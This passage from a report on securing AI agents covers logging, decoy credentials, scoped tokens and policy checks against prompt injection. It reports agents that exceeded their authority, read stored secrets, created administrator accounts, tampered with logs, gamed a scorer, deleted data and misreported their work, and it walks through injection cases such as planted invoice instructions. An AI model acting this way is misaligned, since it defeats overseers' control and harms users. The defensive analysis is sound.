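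OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's monitors of models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that their actions were unauthorised. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate may partly reflect hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one in June.

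### Separate identities and linked records

Giving each agent its own identity lets investigators tell one agent's actions from another's, but in OpenAI's tests, many agents shared one credential for an internal service. Separate identities also make it easier to compare existing accounts with those the company has approved, which the Australian Signals Directorate recommends doing periodically. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts in the internal service. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July, after the service had failed. A daily comparison would probably have revealed the account sooner.

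Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't help detect an attacker who works through an approved agent, because the log correctly names that agent. It also doesn't show which person or text prompted the action.

To trace that, the software around the agent can give each user's request a number and attach that number to every document the agent reads and every call it makes. For the fraudulent payment, the record would connect the clerk's request, the invoice and the transfer. If the finance system also stores the number, staff can search for payments without a matching request. Such a payment would suggest that someone has stolen the token and is bypassing the agent.

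Even a complete record shows what the agent read before it acted, but not which passage caused the action. If the agent had read 40 invoices, any of them could have contained the instruction. If the instruction came from a note saved weeks earlier, investigators also need the record of the session in which it was saved. The six agencies warn that such logs become very large and repetitive, which makes the important entries harder to find. The logs may also contain private emails and customer data, which makes them a target for theft.

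Records of an agent's reasoning can help investigators work out why it acted. In the Hugging Face case, the company inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Reasoning written before an action is better evidence of its purpose than an explanation requested afterwards, such as the one at PocketOS, though it may still be incomplete or misleading.

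### Tamper-evident storage

A log is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs so that the scorer would accept their answers. No attacker was involved, and an attacker would have even more reason to alter them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

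Tamper-evident storage adds a way to detect changes. One common method uses a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short value that changes if anyone alters the text. The system computes a value for each log entry eᵢ from that entry and the value before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two together. If someone edits entry 500, its value changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who has kept a copy of the latest value can then see that the log no longer matches it.

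The auditor's copy has to be out of the agent's reach, because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every value. The rest of the monitoring system has to be out of reach too. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

This method protects log entries only after the system has written them, so it would preserve the invoice agent's misleading entry and cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

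### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that gives access to nothing and raises an alert when anyone uses it. Staff place it where an intruder might look but where no task requires a key. Legitimate work should almost never trigger it, so a decoy produces far fewer false alarms than a detector that checks every action. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but it has not published results.

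Decoys work well for catching agents that look for access they were not given, as the one at PocketOS did. If the token it found had been a decoy, the agent's attempt to use it would have failed and alerted staff, whether or not an attacker was involved.

A decoy would not expose the fraudulent payment, because the invoice agent already holds the only credential it needs. An attacker may also recognise a decoy or find a real key first. A company that uses decoys still has to remove real keys from places where agents can find them.

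### Comparing the report with the real state

Ash's owner discovered the false report by looking in the mailbox. A company can automate this check with a separate program that queries the system after each important task, using a credential the agent doesn't have. The program can confirm that a deleted file is gone, that last night's backup exists, or that the bank's list of payments matches the purchase orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

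A program that checks an agent's report must also look for actions the report leaves out. An agent that truthfully reports paying 12 invoices may have made a thirteenth payment without mentioning it, so the program has to start from the bank's list of payments. It would still miss most data theft, because copying a table leaves the table unchanged. Detecting that kind of theft requires a record of what the agent read and sent.

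### How quickly an alert must lead to a response

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour, and about 320 on the busiest day, so even a response that met both targets could allow a few hundred more actions. Such a response would still have been a great improvement, because the intrusion lasted more than four days.

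Software can respond faster than staff. The six agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. But a false alarm stops legitimate work, and an attacker who learns what triggers the shutdown could use it to halt a company's agents. An automatic response also comes too late if the first harmful action is enough to cause the damage. At PocketOS, an alert could have sped up the recovery but not prevented the deletion.

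## Limiting what an agent's credentials can do

A narrow credential, unlike an alert, limits the damage before anyone has noticed a problem.

### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to take an action only if the user may take it, the agent may take it and the task requires it. In set notation, its effective access is

E = U ∩ A ∩ T,

where U is what the person making the request may do, A is what the company lets this agent do for anyone, and T is what the task requires (roughly Kanchi's "assignment").

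Without a check on the user's permissions (U), the agent becomes a confused deputy, using its own access to do things the user isn't allowed to do. In the six agencies' patching scenario, an employee outside the IT group gets an agent to delete firewall logs, which a check against that employee's own permissions would have stopped. Without limits on the agent itself (A), a finance director's agent could approve any payment the director can. Without limits for the task (T), the agent could use every permission it shares with its user, whatever the request was.

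An agent that runs on a schedule or reacts to incoming messages has no user at the keyboard. U should then be the permissions of whoever set up the job. If a stranger's message triggers the agent, U should include only what that stranger may see and do.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar design with a permission ceiling for each role, a classifier that identifies the task's context, and a list of forbidden permission combinations. The list is a useful addition because an intersection checks each permission separately and misses harmful combinations.

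### A support agent before and after

Suppose a company has 500,000 customers, and a support worker asks an agent to answer a ticket about a late parcel. The agent currently shares a service account with the billing and reporting software, and that account allows every action in the table. The last column shows the result of applying the intersection rule.

| Action | Worker may (U) | Agent may (A) | Ticket requires (T) | Allowed |
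|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's record and orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reply on this ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read other customers' records | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Refund up to $50 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Refund more than $50 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Email any address | Yes | No | No | No |
| Export the customer table | No | Yes, for managers | No | No |

The support software can work out T from the customer account used to open the ticket. It must not rely on the ticket's text for this, since an attacker may have written it.

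| Blast radius | Shared service account | Token for this ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records exposed | 500,000 | 1 |
| Money at risk | Any refund the system accepts | None |
| Where the agent can send data | Any address | This ticket |
| How long a stolen token works | Until someone replaces it | 15 minutes |

An attacker who controls the agent for a day would get a new token with each ticket, so at 300 tickets a day they could reach 300 records. If a customer is owed a refund, the software that issues the tokens can create another for that refund alone. This software becomes the most valuable target, because whoever controls it can create any token.

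### Agent identities and short-lived tokens

Limiting an agent's permissions requires a way to tell the agent from its user. *Back to the Future*, an article by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how users commonly share their credentials with agents, which makes the two indistinguishable. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A framework called SPIFFE can issue such identities to running programs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that companies keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to any agent or key not in it.

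The next step is to make the agent's tokens expire soon after the job. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, though it does little if the thief also gets the refresh token.

DPoP, an extension of the OAuth standard, makes a stolen token harder to use. The agent's software holds a private key, the token identifies the matching public key, and the software signs a fresh proof for every request. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key, but an attacker who controls the machine holding the key can still sign valid proofs.

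### Tokens for one service and one task

A token should also specify the service it is for (its audience), and every service should reject tokens issued for another. Otherwise, the operator of a malicious tool could take the token an agent sends to the tool and use it to access the company's finance system.

Limiting a token to one task requires more detail than an ordinary scope contains. A scope might allow an agent to "issue refunds", whereas an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express "refund up to $40 on order 1182". The service has to interpret and enforce that limit, and many services offer nothing so precise. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 apps connected to Google accounts and found signs that Google's scopes were too coarse, so that apps had to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. If a service offers only broad scopes, as Railway apparently did for the commands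 its tokens allowed, the company needs its own software between the agent and the service to apply narrower ones.

### Delegation that records the user and the agent

The internet standard OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693, 2020) provides a way to combine the two identities. For the support ticket, it could work as follows.

1. The support software holds a token that represents the worker, and the agent has a token of its own.
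2. The agent's software sends both to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and names the service and scope it wants.
3. The server checks that this agent may act for this worker and issues a new token. The token gives the worker as its subject and the agent in a field called "act".
4. The customer database reads both names, applies both sets of permissions and records both in its log.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the worker. The database then can't detect that an agent was involved, so a company that wants to apply the intersection rule has to use delegation. Exchanging a token doesn't automatically narrow its permissions, because the authorisation server's policy determines the new token's scope.

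If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, nested "act" fields can show the whole chain. But under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor and treat earlier actors as information, so the chain is more useful for investigating incidents than for limiting access.

### Narrowing a token when passing it on

A sub-agent that only looks up a delivery date should get less access than the agent that called it. With macaroons, a token design that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014, any holder can add a restriction without contacting the issuer. The service keeps a secret key K and computes a signature s₀ = H(K, id) from the token's identifier, where H is a keyed hash function. To add a restriction r₁, such as "only order 1182", the holder computes

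s₁ = H(s₀, r₁)

and passes on id, r₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way. To remove r₁ it would need s₀, which it cannot work out from s₁. The service knows K, so it can recompute the signatures and check every restriction.

According to NIST, a draft specification called Transaction Tokens aims to carry authorisation details along a chain of people and agents, and to reduce access at each step. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling on a coding agent's authority before the agent reads any repository text or tool output. When the agent delegates, it proposes a grant of authority for the sub-agent. Text planted in the repository or tool output may still cause a bad delegation, but the sub-agent's authority cannot exceed the ceiling.

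### Access on demand and revocation

An agent may not know at the start which permissions it will need, so it can ask for each one when a step requires it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compared this approach with planning the whole workflow in advance, using 23,448 workflows built from Google's published lists of methods and scopes. Both approaches led to the same minimum access in 98.8% to 99.5% of the workflows. At least on Google's services, then, a company loses little by not granting every permission in advance.

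An agent's access also has to end when the agent no longer needs it. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that a system can authorise each call correctly and still fail to maintain least privilege over the whole task. An agent that needed to read payroll data at 9:00 may still hold that permission at 11:00, when it opens a stranger's email.

Revoking a token is meant to end access before the token expires, but many services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. A company can accept that if the token lasts 15 minutes, but not if it lasts 90 days. The six agencies recommend that services instead check with a central system before every request that the token is still valid. This adds a delay, and the agent stops working whenever the central system is down. A company also can't revoke tokens it has lost track of.

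### Keeping secrets away from the model

A model can use a service without seeing the user's password or access token for it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the user's real credentials in a separate store and gives the agent only a session token, which it attaches to each tool call. A checker outside the model intercepts the call, verifies that the session's permissions cover it, and then forwards it with the real credential. A planted instruction to print the user's Gmail token would fail, because the agent does not have that token.

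Keeping credentials out of an agent's context does not fully prevent misuse, although Noyan writes that "a credential that does not exist in an agent's context cannot be misused". The token at PocketOS was not in the agent's context until the agent found it in a file. Fisher and Galluzzo note that companies often leave keys in configuration files, notes and logs, so the company has to remove them from everything the agent can read, and run the credential store where the agent's shell cannot reach it. Users can also bring a secret back into the conversation if an agent asks them for a password. A compromised agent can still request harmful actions that its permissions cover, as it can with a wallet service that holds the keys.

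### The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now includes many of these mechanisms. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits. An unknown share of these are automated, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

In MCP, an authorisation server issues the token, and the server that offers the tools checks it. The protocol's July 2026 specification requires the agent's software to name the intended server when it requests a token. The tool server must accept only tokens issued for it, and must not pass any token it receives to another service. WorkOS (2026), which sells login and authorisation software, says developers still often fail to name the server or check that the token was issued for it, although the protocol has required the server to be named since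 June 2025.

The rules on how much access to request are weaker. Under the Model Context Protocol documentation, agents' software "should" request only the scopes it needs, starting with those the server specifies when it first refuses a request. If the server specifies none, the software requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to be minimal, but a developer who includes every scope will hand out broad tokens by default.

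According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, the July revision also clarifies that software should keep its earlier scopes when it requests more. Users then don't have to approve those scopes again, but the software's access grows over a long session, which is the problem *CreepScope* describes.

A developer can also skip all of this, because authorisation in MCP is still optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the previous revision, exempts tool servers that communicate directly with the agent on the same computer. These servers normally take their credentials from environment settings, which an agent with shell access may be able to read.

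### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is considering how companies could combine existing standards for this purpose. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, sets out the plan and lists MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the candidates, along with a standard for creating and revoking accounts across systems. The project covers agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources, such as one a stranger sends to a company's website.

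The paper consists largely of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable". *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) says the paper received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") summarises those comments and invites more. The project's planned practice guide has not appeared, so companies have standards for the individual parts but no official example of how to combine them.

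### The Five Eyes advice and wider use

The guidance from the six agencies, whose five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, is more definite. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, a day before CISA did. On privilege, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations:

- limit each permission to the exact resources, operations and period the task needs;
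- replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete;
- require a fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call;
- forbid agents to change their own privileges, or to delegate without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

Taken literally, their advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out even the narrow support agent, because a customer's address is personal data. It would also rule out most of the uses companies are paying for.

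NIST's concept paper assumes that agents will be used more widely. Two of its three examples are agents that analyse security data and may act on it, and agents that help deploy software. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that security data carries a higher risk, but they argue that identity and access controls allow organisations to gain the benefits of agents. Avoiding agents can also slow security work. Hugging Face used language models to cut the analysis of its intrusion from days to hours, and that work involved highly sensitive logs.

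The disagreement is partly about timing. The agencies' advice is meant for a period when standards and tests are immature, and they recommend expanding an agent's access in stages. They also describe approvals for moderate-stakes and high-stakes actions, which an organisation would hardly need if it followed the low-risk rule. Their caution is well founded as long as most agents hold broad, permanent credentials. But access and reversibility seem a better basis for the decision than the subject of the task. An agent that can read one customer record for 15 minutes poses a different risk from one that can export the whole customer table.

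### Whether permissions can follow the task

The main objection to these limits is that an agent's assignments change by the hour and nobody can rewrite permissions that fast. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why permissions are harder to set for agents than for phone apps. An app's developer knows what it does and can declare its permissions at installation, but an agent has no fixed purpose until someone types a request.

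In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Within GitLab, the agent only needs to open that page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could clear the agent's context before working out new permissions, but then the agent loses its record of what it has done. If the system keeps the context, it has to choose the new permissions with text from strangers still in it. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as an open research problem.

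The objection is weaker for repetitive work. A support desk may handle 300 tickets a day, but nearly all need the same few permissions, each time for a different customer. The company can write those permissions once as a template and have software fill in the customer's number, so only the tokens change by the hour. A coding agent that works out its next step as it goes has no such template, so its permissions have to be derived from the task.

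Using a second language model to choose an agent's permissions is flexible, but that model can make mistakes too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended. MiniScope uses ordinary software to choose permissions instead.

### How MiniScope derives permissions

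MiniScope starts from each service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that authorise each method (an operation such as reading an email). If everything one scope allows is also allowed by another, MiniScope places the narrower scope below the broader one. The agent turns the user's request into a plan of calls, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, subject to Σ x_v ≥ 1 for each call, summed over the scopes that authorise it.

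Here x_v is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if not, and cost(v) is the number of methods that v allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always work, because one scope may cover several calls. Suppose a plan reads an order and an address, and the service offers these invented scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order reader | Read an order, read past orders | 2 |
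| Address reader | Read an address, read past addresses | 2 |
| Dispatch | Read an order, read an address, change an address | 3 |

The two readers together cost 4, so the solver picks Dispatch.

If the plan needs scopes that the agent does not yet have, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse them or allow them once, until the session ends, or always. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete the email afterwards. The agent's new plan includes the deletion, so MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to Gmail, which the user can refuse.

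Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests that a language model had written. They compared the solver with language models that chose scopes for the same plans. Commercial models from 2025 matched the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open-weight models in 20% to 34%. MiniScope could not score worse than the models in this comparison, because its own answer was the standard. The speed results are more informative. For tasks across several applications, MiniScope raised the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, while the version that used GPT-5 to choose scopes took 20.50 seconds.

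The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It could also modify and delete emails, although its interface mentioned only reading them. The vendors may have changed these connectors since 2025, but a company can use such a solver to find excess permissions without ever running it live.

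In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted simulated users to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their habits. Users who approved everything permanently saw only a few prompts, but the agent then kept every permission it had ever needed.

### What MiniScope leaves unsolved

MiniScope finds the least privilege needed for the agent's plan, which may differ from the user's request. If an attacker's planted text has changed the plan, the solver computes permissions for the changed plan, and only the user can refuse them. In the Gmail example, the user did want a reply, and a single permission prompt covered both sending it and deletion rights. Anthropic's users approved nearly every permission prompt, so many people would probably have clicked "allow" on this one.

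A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. In the invented example, Dispatch allows fewer methods than the two readers together, but one of Dispatch's methods changes data, so a cautious company would prefer the readers. Xu looked for such cases in tasks generated from Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables. On Microsoft Graph, which gives access to Microsoft 365 data, 29.8% to 33.3% of the tasks had several minimal sets, none of which contained another. On Google's services, 3.2% did. For instance, an agent can read the details of a BigQuery project with either a scope that allows 286 methods, including some that write data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 methods across more services.

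MiniScope settles such cases by counting the methods each option allows, though a company can substitute its own weights. These rates describe the tables, not agents' actual work, but they show that "least" sometimes depends on which harm a company fears more. Xu proposes showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. This seems right for lasting permissions, but it would make frequent prompts even harder to read.

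Narrow permissions can add up across several agents, a case that Zhu and colleagues also leave to future work. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) recommends checking which agents can message another agent or write to something it reads, and treating the second agent's permissions as potentially available to the first. The Cline attack probably had this structure, since the sorting agent could change a cache that the release job loaded. Parisel's method would also flag many harmless pairs, and the company has to choose the threshold at which a connection counts as dangerous.

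MiniScope does not stop misuse within a scope the user has granted. An agent that gets permission to send email for a legitimate reply can also email an attacker, because the scope covers any recipient. Zhu and colleagues suggest also checking each call's arguments, such as the recipient's address. They made this check optional because they expect users who must approve every recipient to soon stop reading the prompts.

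## Checking each action before it runs

An agent with a narrow scope can still make harmful calls. The invoice agent must be able to pay suppliers, and the finance system accepts any payment within the agent's scope. The clerk's task might require a payment of $4,850 to the account a supplier has used for years. If the agent instead sends the $4,850 to an account number hidden in an invoice, the payment is theft, but the call uses the same tool and the same valid token. Only the account number and its source differ. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about permission to send email.

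A policy check examines these details before each call runs.

### A check for the invoice agent

The check below takes the tool, its arguments, the origin of each argument and the task. It returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", and "ask" holds the call until a person decides.

```
function check(tool, args, origin, task):
    if tool not in task.allowed_tools:
        return DENY
    if tool is read-only:
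        return ALLOW
    if tool == "create_payment":
        order = purchase_orders.find(args.order_id)
        if order not in task.orders:
            return DENY
        if args.amount != order.amount:
            return DENY
        if origin["account"] != "supplier register":
            return ASK
        return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

An ordinary program runs these tests, so wording in an invoice cannot override them, but the program's inputs have to be reliable. Software outside the model must record each argument's origin, because a misled model could report a false one. The list of orders must come from the clerk's request, not from the agent's summary of it. The agent must not be able to edit the supplier register, because planted text could make it add the false account there first. The last line blocks every call that the policy's author did not foresee.

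Someone has to write such a policy for every kind of task, and tracking where data came from requires changing how the agent handles it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

### Progent: rules on tools and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a check that looks at the tool and its arguments but not at their origin. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when the arguments meet a condition, such as a fixed recipient. When the agent proposes a call, Progent does the following:

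1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the rules that forbid, then the rules that allow.
3. It applies the first rule whose condition the arguments meet.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

The agent then gets an error message with the reason and can continue with the rest of the task.

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading emails and posting. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule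 allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

The same planted text could mislead the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that settles logical formulas, decides this without a language model. Any other change needs approval, which was the case for 6% of the proposed changes in tests.

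Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

To simulate a careless user, the test software approved every request to widen a policy. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore reflects the policies GPT-4o wrote, not the solver's guarantee, which helps only if someone refuses some requests. Without any updates, the first policy reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

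Progent assumes the user's request is honest. It does not cover attacks that need only the access the task requires. Shi and colleagues removed two such attacks from AgentDojo, both of which steered the agent towards a different but real hotel.

### Mandatory access control for agents

Under mandatory access control, central rules determine what may access what, and individual programs cannot change them. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), Ji, Wu and colleagues apply this to agents through a system called SEAgent. Its rules concern the path information took to reach a tool.

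Developers first label every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels cover, among other things, whether it deals with the outside world, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effects are, and whether anyone has vetted the content it returns. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph in which the nodes are users, agents, tool calls and databases, and the arrows are flows of information. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for a path that matches a rule. One rule reads, in simplified form:

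```
DENY   tool A -> ... -> tool B
WHEN   A returns unvetted outside content
  AND  B writes or executes
  AND  B's sensitivity is moderate or high
```

Rules can also return "allow" or "ask". SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and allows the call if none matches. Progent blocks unmatched calls by default, so a missing rule there stops legitimate work, whereas in SEAgent it lets an attack through.

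The graph includes messages between agents, so SEAgent can stop a confused deputy attack that involves two of them. In one of the paper's examples, a web search agent from an unverified source tells a smart lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, and the lock agent is trustworthy, but the path from one to the other matches a rule, so SEAgent denies the call.

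On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced attack success from 39.1% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a benchmark without attacks. The table shows the percentage of correct tool calls.

| Tools needed for the task | Without SEAgent | With SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| Two | 79.3 | 71.3 |
| Three or more | 63.4 | 67.9 |

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of these tasks. That result does not apply to AgentDojo, where many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on text it has just read, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The rule above would block that payment if the file counted as unvetted outside content.

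The design assumes that the tools are trustworthy, that the labels are right and stay right, and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them. The PocketOS deletion violated the last assumption. No outside text caused the deletion, so a rule based on where such text has flowed would not have caught it.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

Debenedetti and colleagues published a system called CaMeL in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second, isolated model extracts values, such as a date, from emails, web pages and other outside text. An interpreter runs the plan and attaches to each value a record of its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on its arguments and these records. Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan,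 though it can still change a value.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results for CaMeL. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded.

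CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the policies are right. Its developers also demonstrated two ways to leak data despite its protections. In one, the attacker learns something from whether the program stops with an error.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

A plan written in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what an email says. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the agent still decides step by step. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and with the set of people who may read it. If the agent combines x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and

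readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. A tool call that has consequences may run only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and a tool call may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Under the first rule, an ordinary agent that reads one untrusted email cannot act for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the contents to a tool without reading them, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question, such as whether the email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

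Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had scored wrongly, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
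| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but the basic agent is also subject to the checks. Compared with an ordinary agent without checks, FIDES lowers average task completion over the four settings from 84% to 50%. Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES led the checked basic agent by 16 points instead of 8, and current models would probably lose less. The rest of the loss is deliberate, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

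The guarantee depends on correct labels and on trustworthy user messages and tool descriptions. It covers only data the agent passes on directly, so an attacker who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn something from the choice, as in the earlier example of an agent choosing among 64 permitted web pages.

### One injected invoice under two kinds of check

Suppose an invoice from an existing supplier contains hidden instructions for the agent to email the supplier list to an outside address and pay the invoice into an account ending in 4471. A rule-based check lets the agent read invoices and orders and make payments of up to $5,000. A data-flow check uses labels like those in FIDES and lets the payment amount come from the purchase order and the account number from the supplier register.

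| Proposed call | Rules on tools and arguments | Data-flow check |
|---|---|---|
| Email the supplier list to the outside address | Deny: no rule allows email | Deny: the recipient may not read the list |
| Pay $4,850 to the account ending in 4471 | Allow: the amount is below $5,000 | Deny or ask: the account number came from the invoice |
| Pay $4,850 to the account in the register | Allow | Allow |

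Rules catch the email because the task never needed that tool, but they miss the false account because the task does need payments. A stricter rule could allow payments only to listed supplier accounts, like the lists of approved recipients for trading agents, but someone would have to keep the list up to date. The data-flow check has trouble with new suppliers because their first invoice may be the only source of their account number, so the check can't distinguish an honest new number from 4471.

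Ji and colleagues found a case like this in CaMeL. A homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. An attacker has added text to the message that gives a different ID. CaMeL follows the correct plan, reads the message, and gives the attacker access. A policy that rejected IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but also the homeowner's legitimate request. When a decision in the task depends on outside text, a check can only block the action or ask someone.

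### Later tests and adaptive attacks

The 2025 results for Progent, CaMeL and FIDES come mainly from tests against attacks that predate these defences. Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters for malicious text looked just as strong in such tests, until attackers adapted to them and broke most of a group of twelve defences more than 90% of the time.

The broadest adaptive test so far suggests that checks on actions hold up better than filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise each planted text according to whether earlier versions had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success rose from zero to 28.0% against a filter called PIGuard, but reached only 7.7% against Progent. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed legitimate tasks on four of the five models.

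Undefended agents were most vulnerable when the user told them to follow instructions in outside text, for example by asking them to do everything on an online to-do list. Progent remained effective even on these tasks because it often limited the agent to read-only tools, but an agent with only those tools cannot carry out most to-do lists.

In a smaller study, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds such defences, tested Progent with a small open model, using planted text designed to mislead the policy writer. This text succeeded less often than the standard attack (2.6% against 4.2%), perhaps because disguising the instruction also made it less persuasive to the agent. *APEX* (2026), also a smaller study, found that AutoDojo's attacks did little better than the original ones against an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results of adaptive attacks also depend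 on the model.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reran Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo's full set of 629 attacks and 97 legitimate tasks. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Defence and test | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original test | 0 | 77 |
| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* | 0 | 29.9 |
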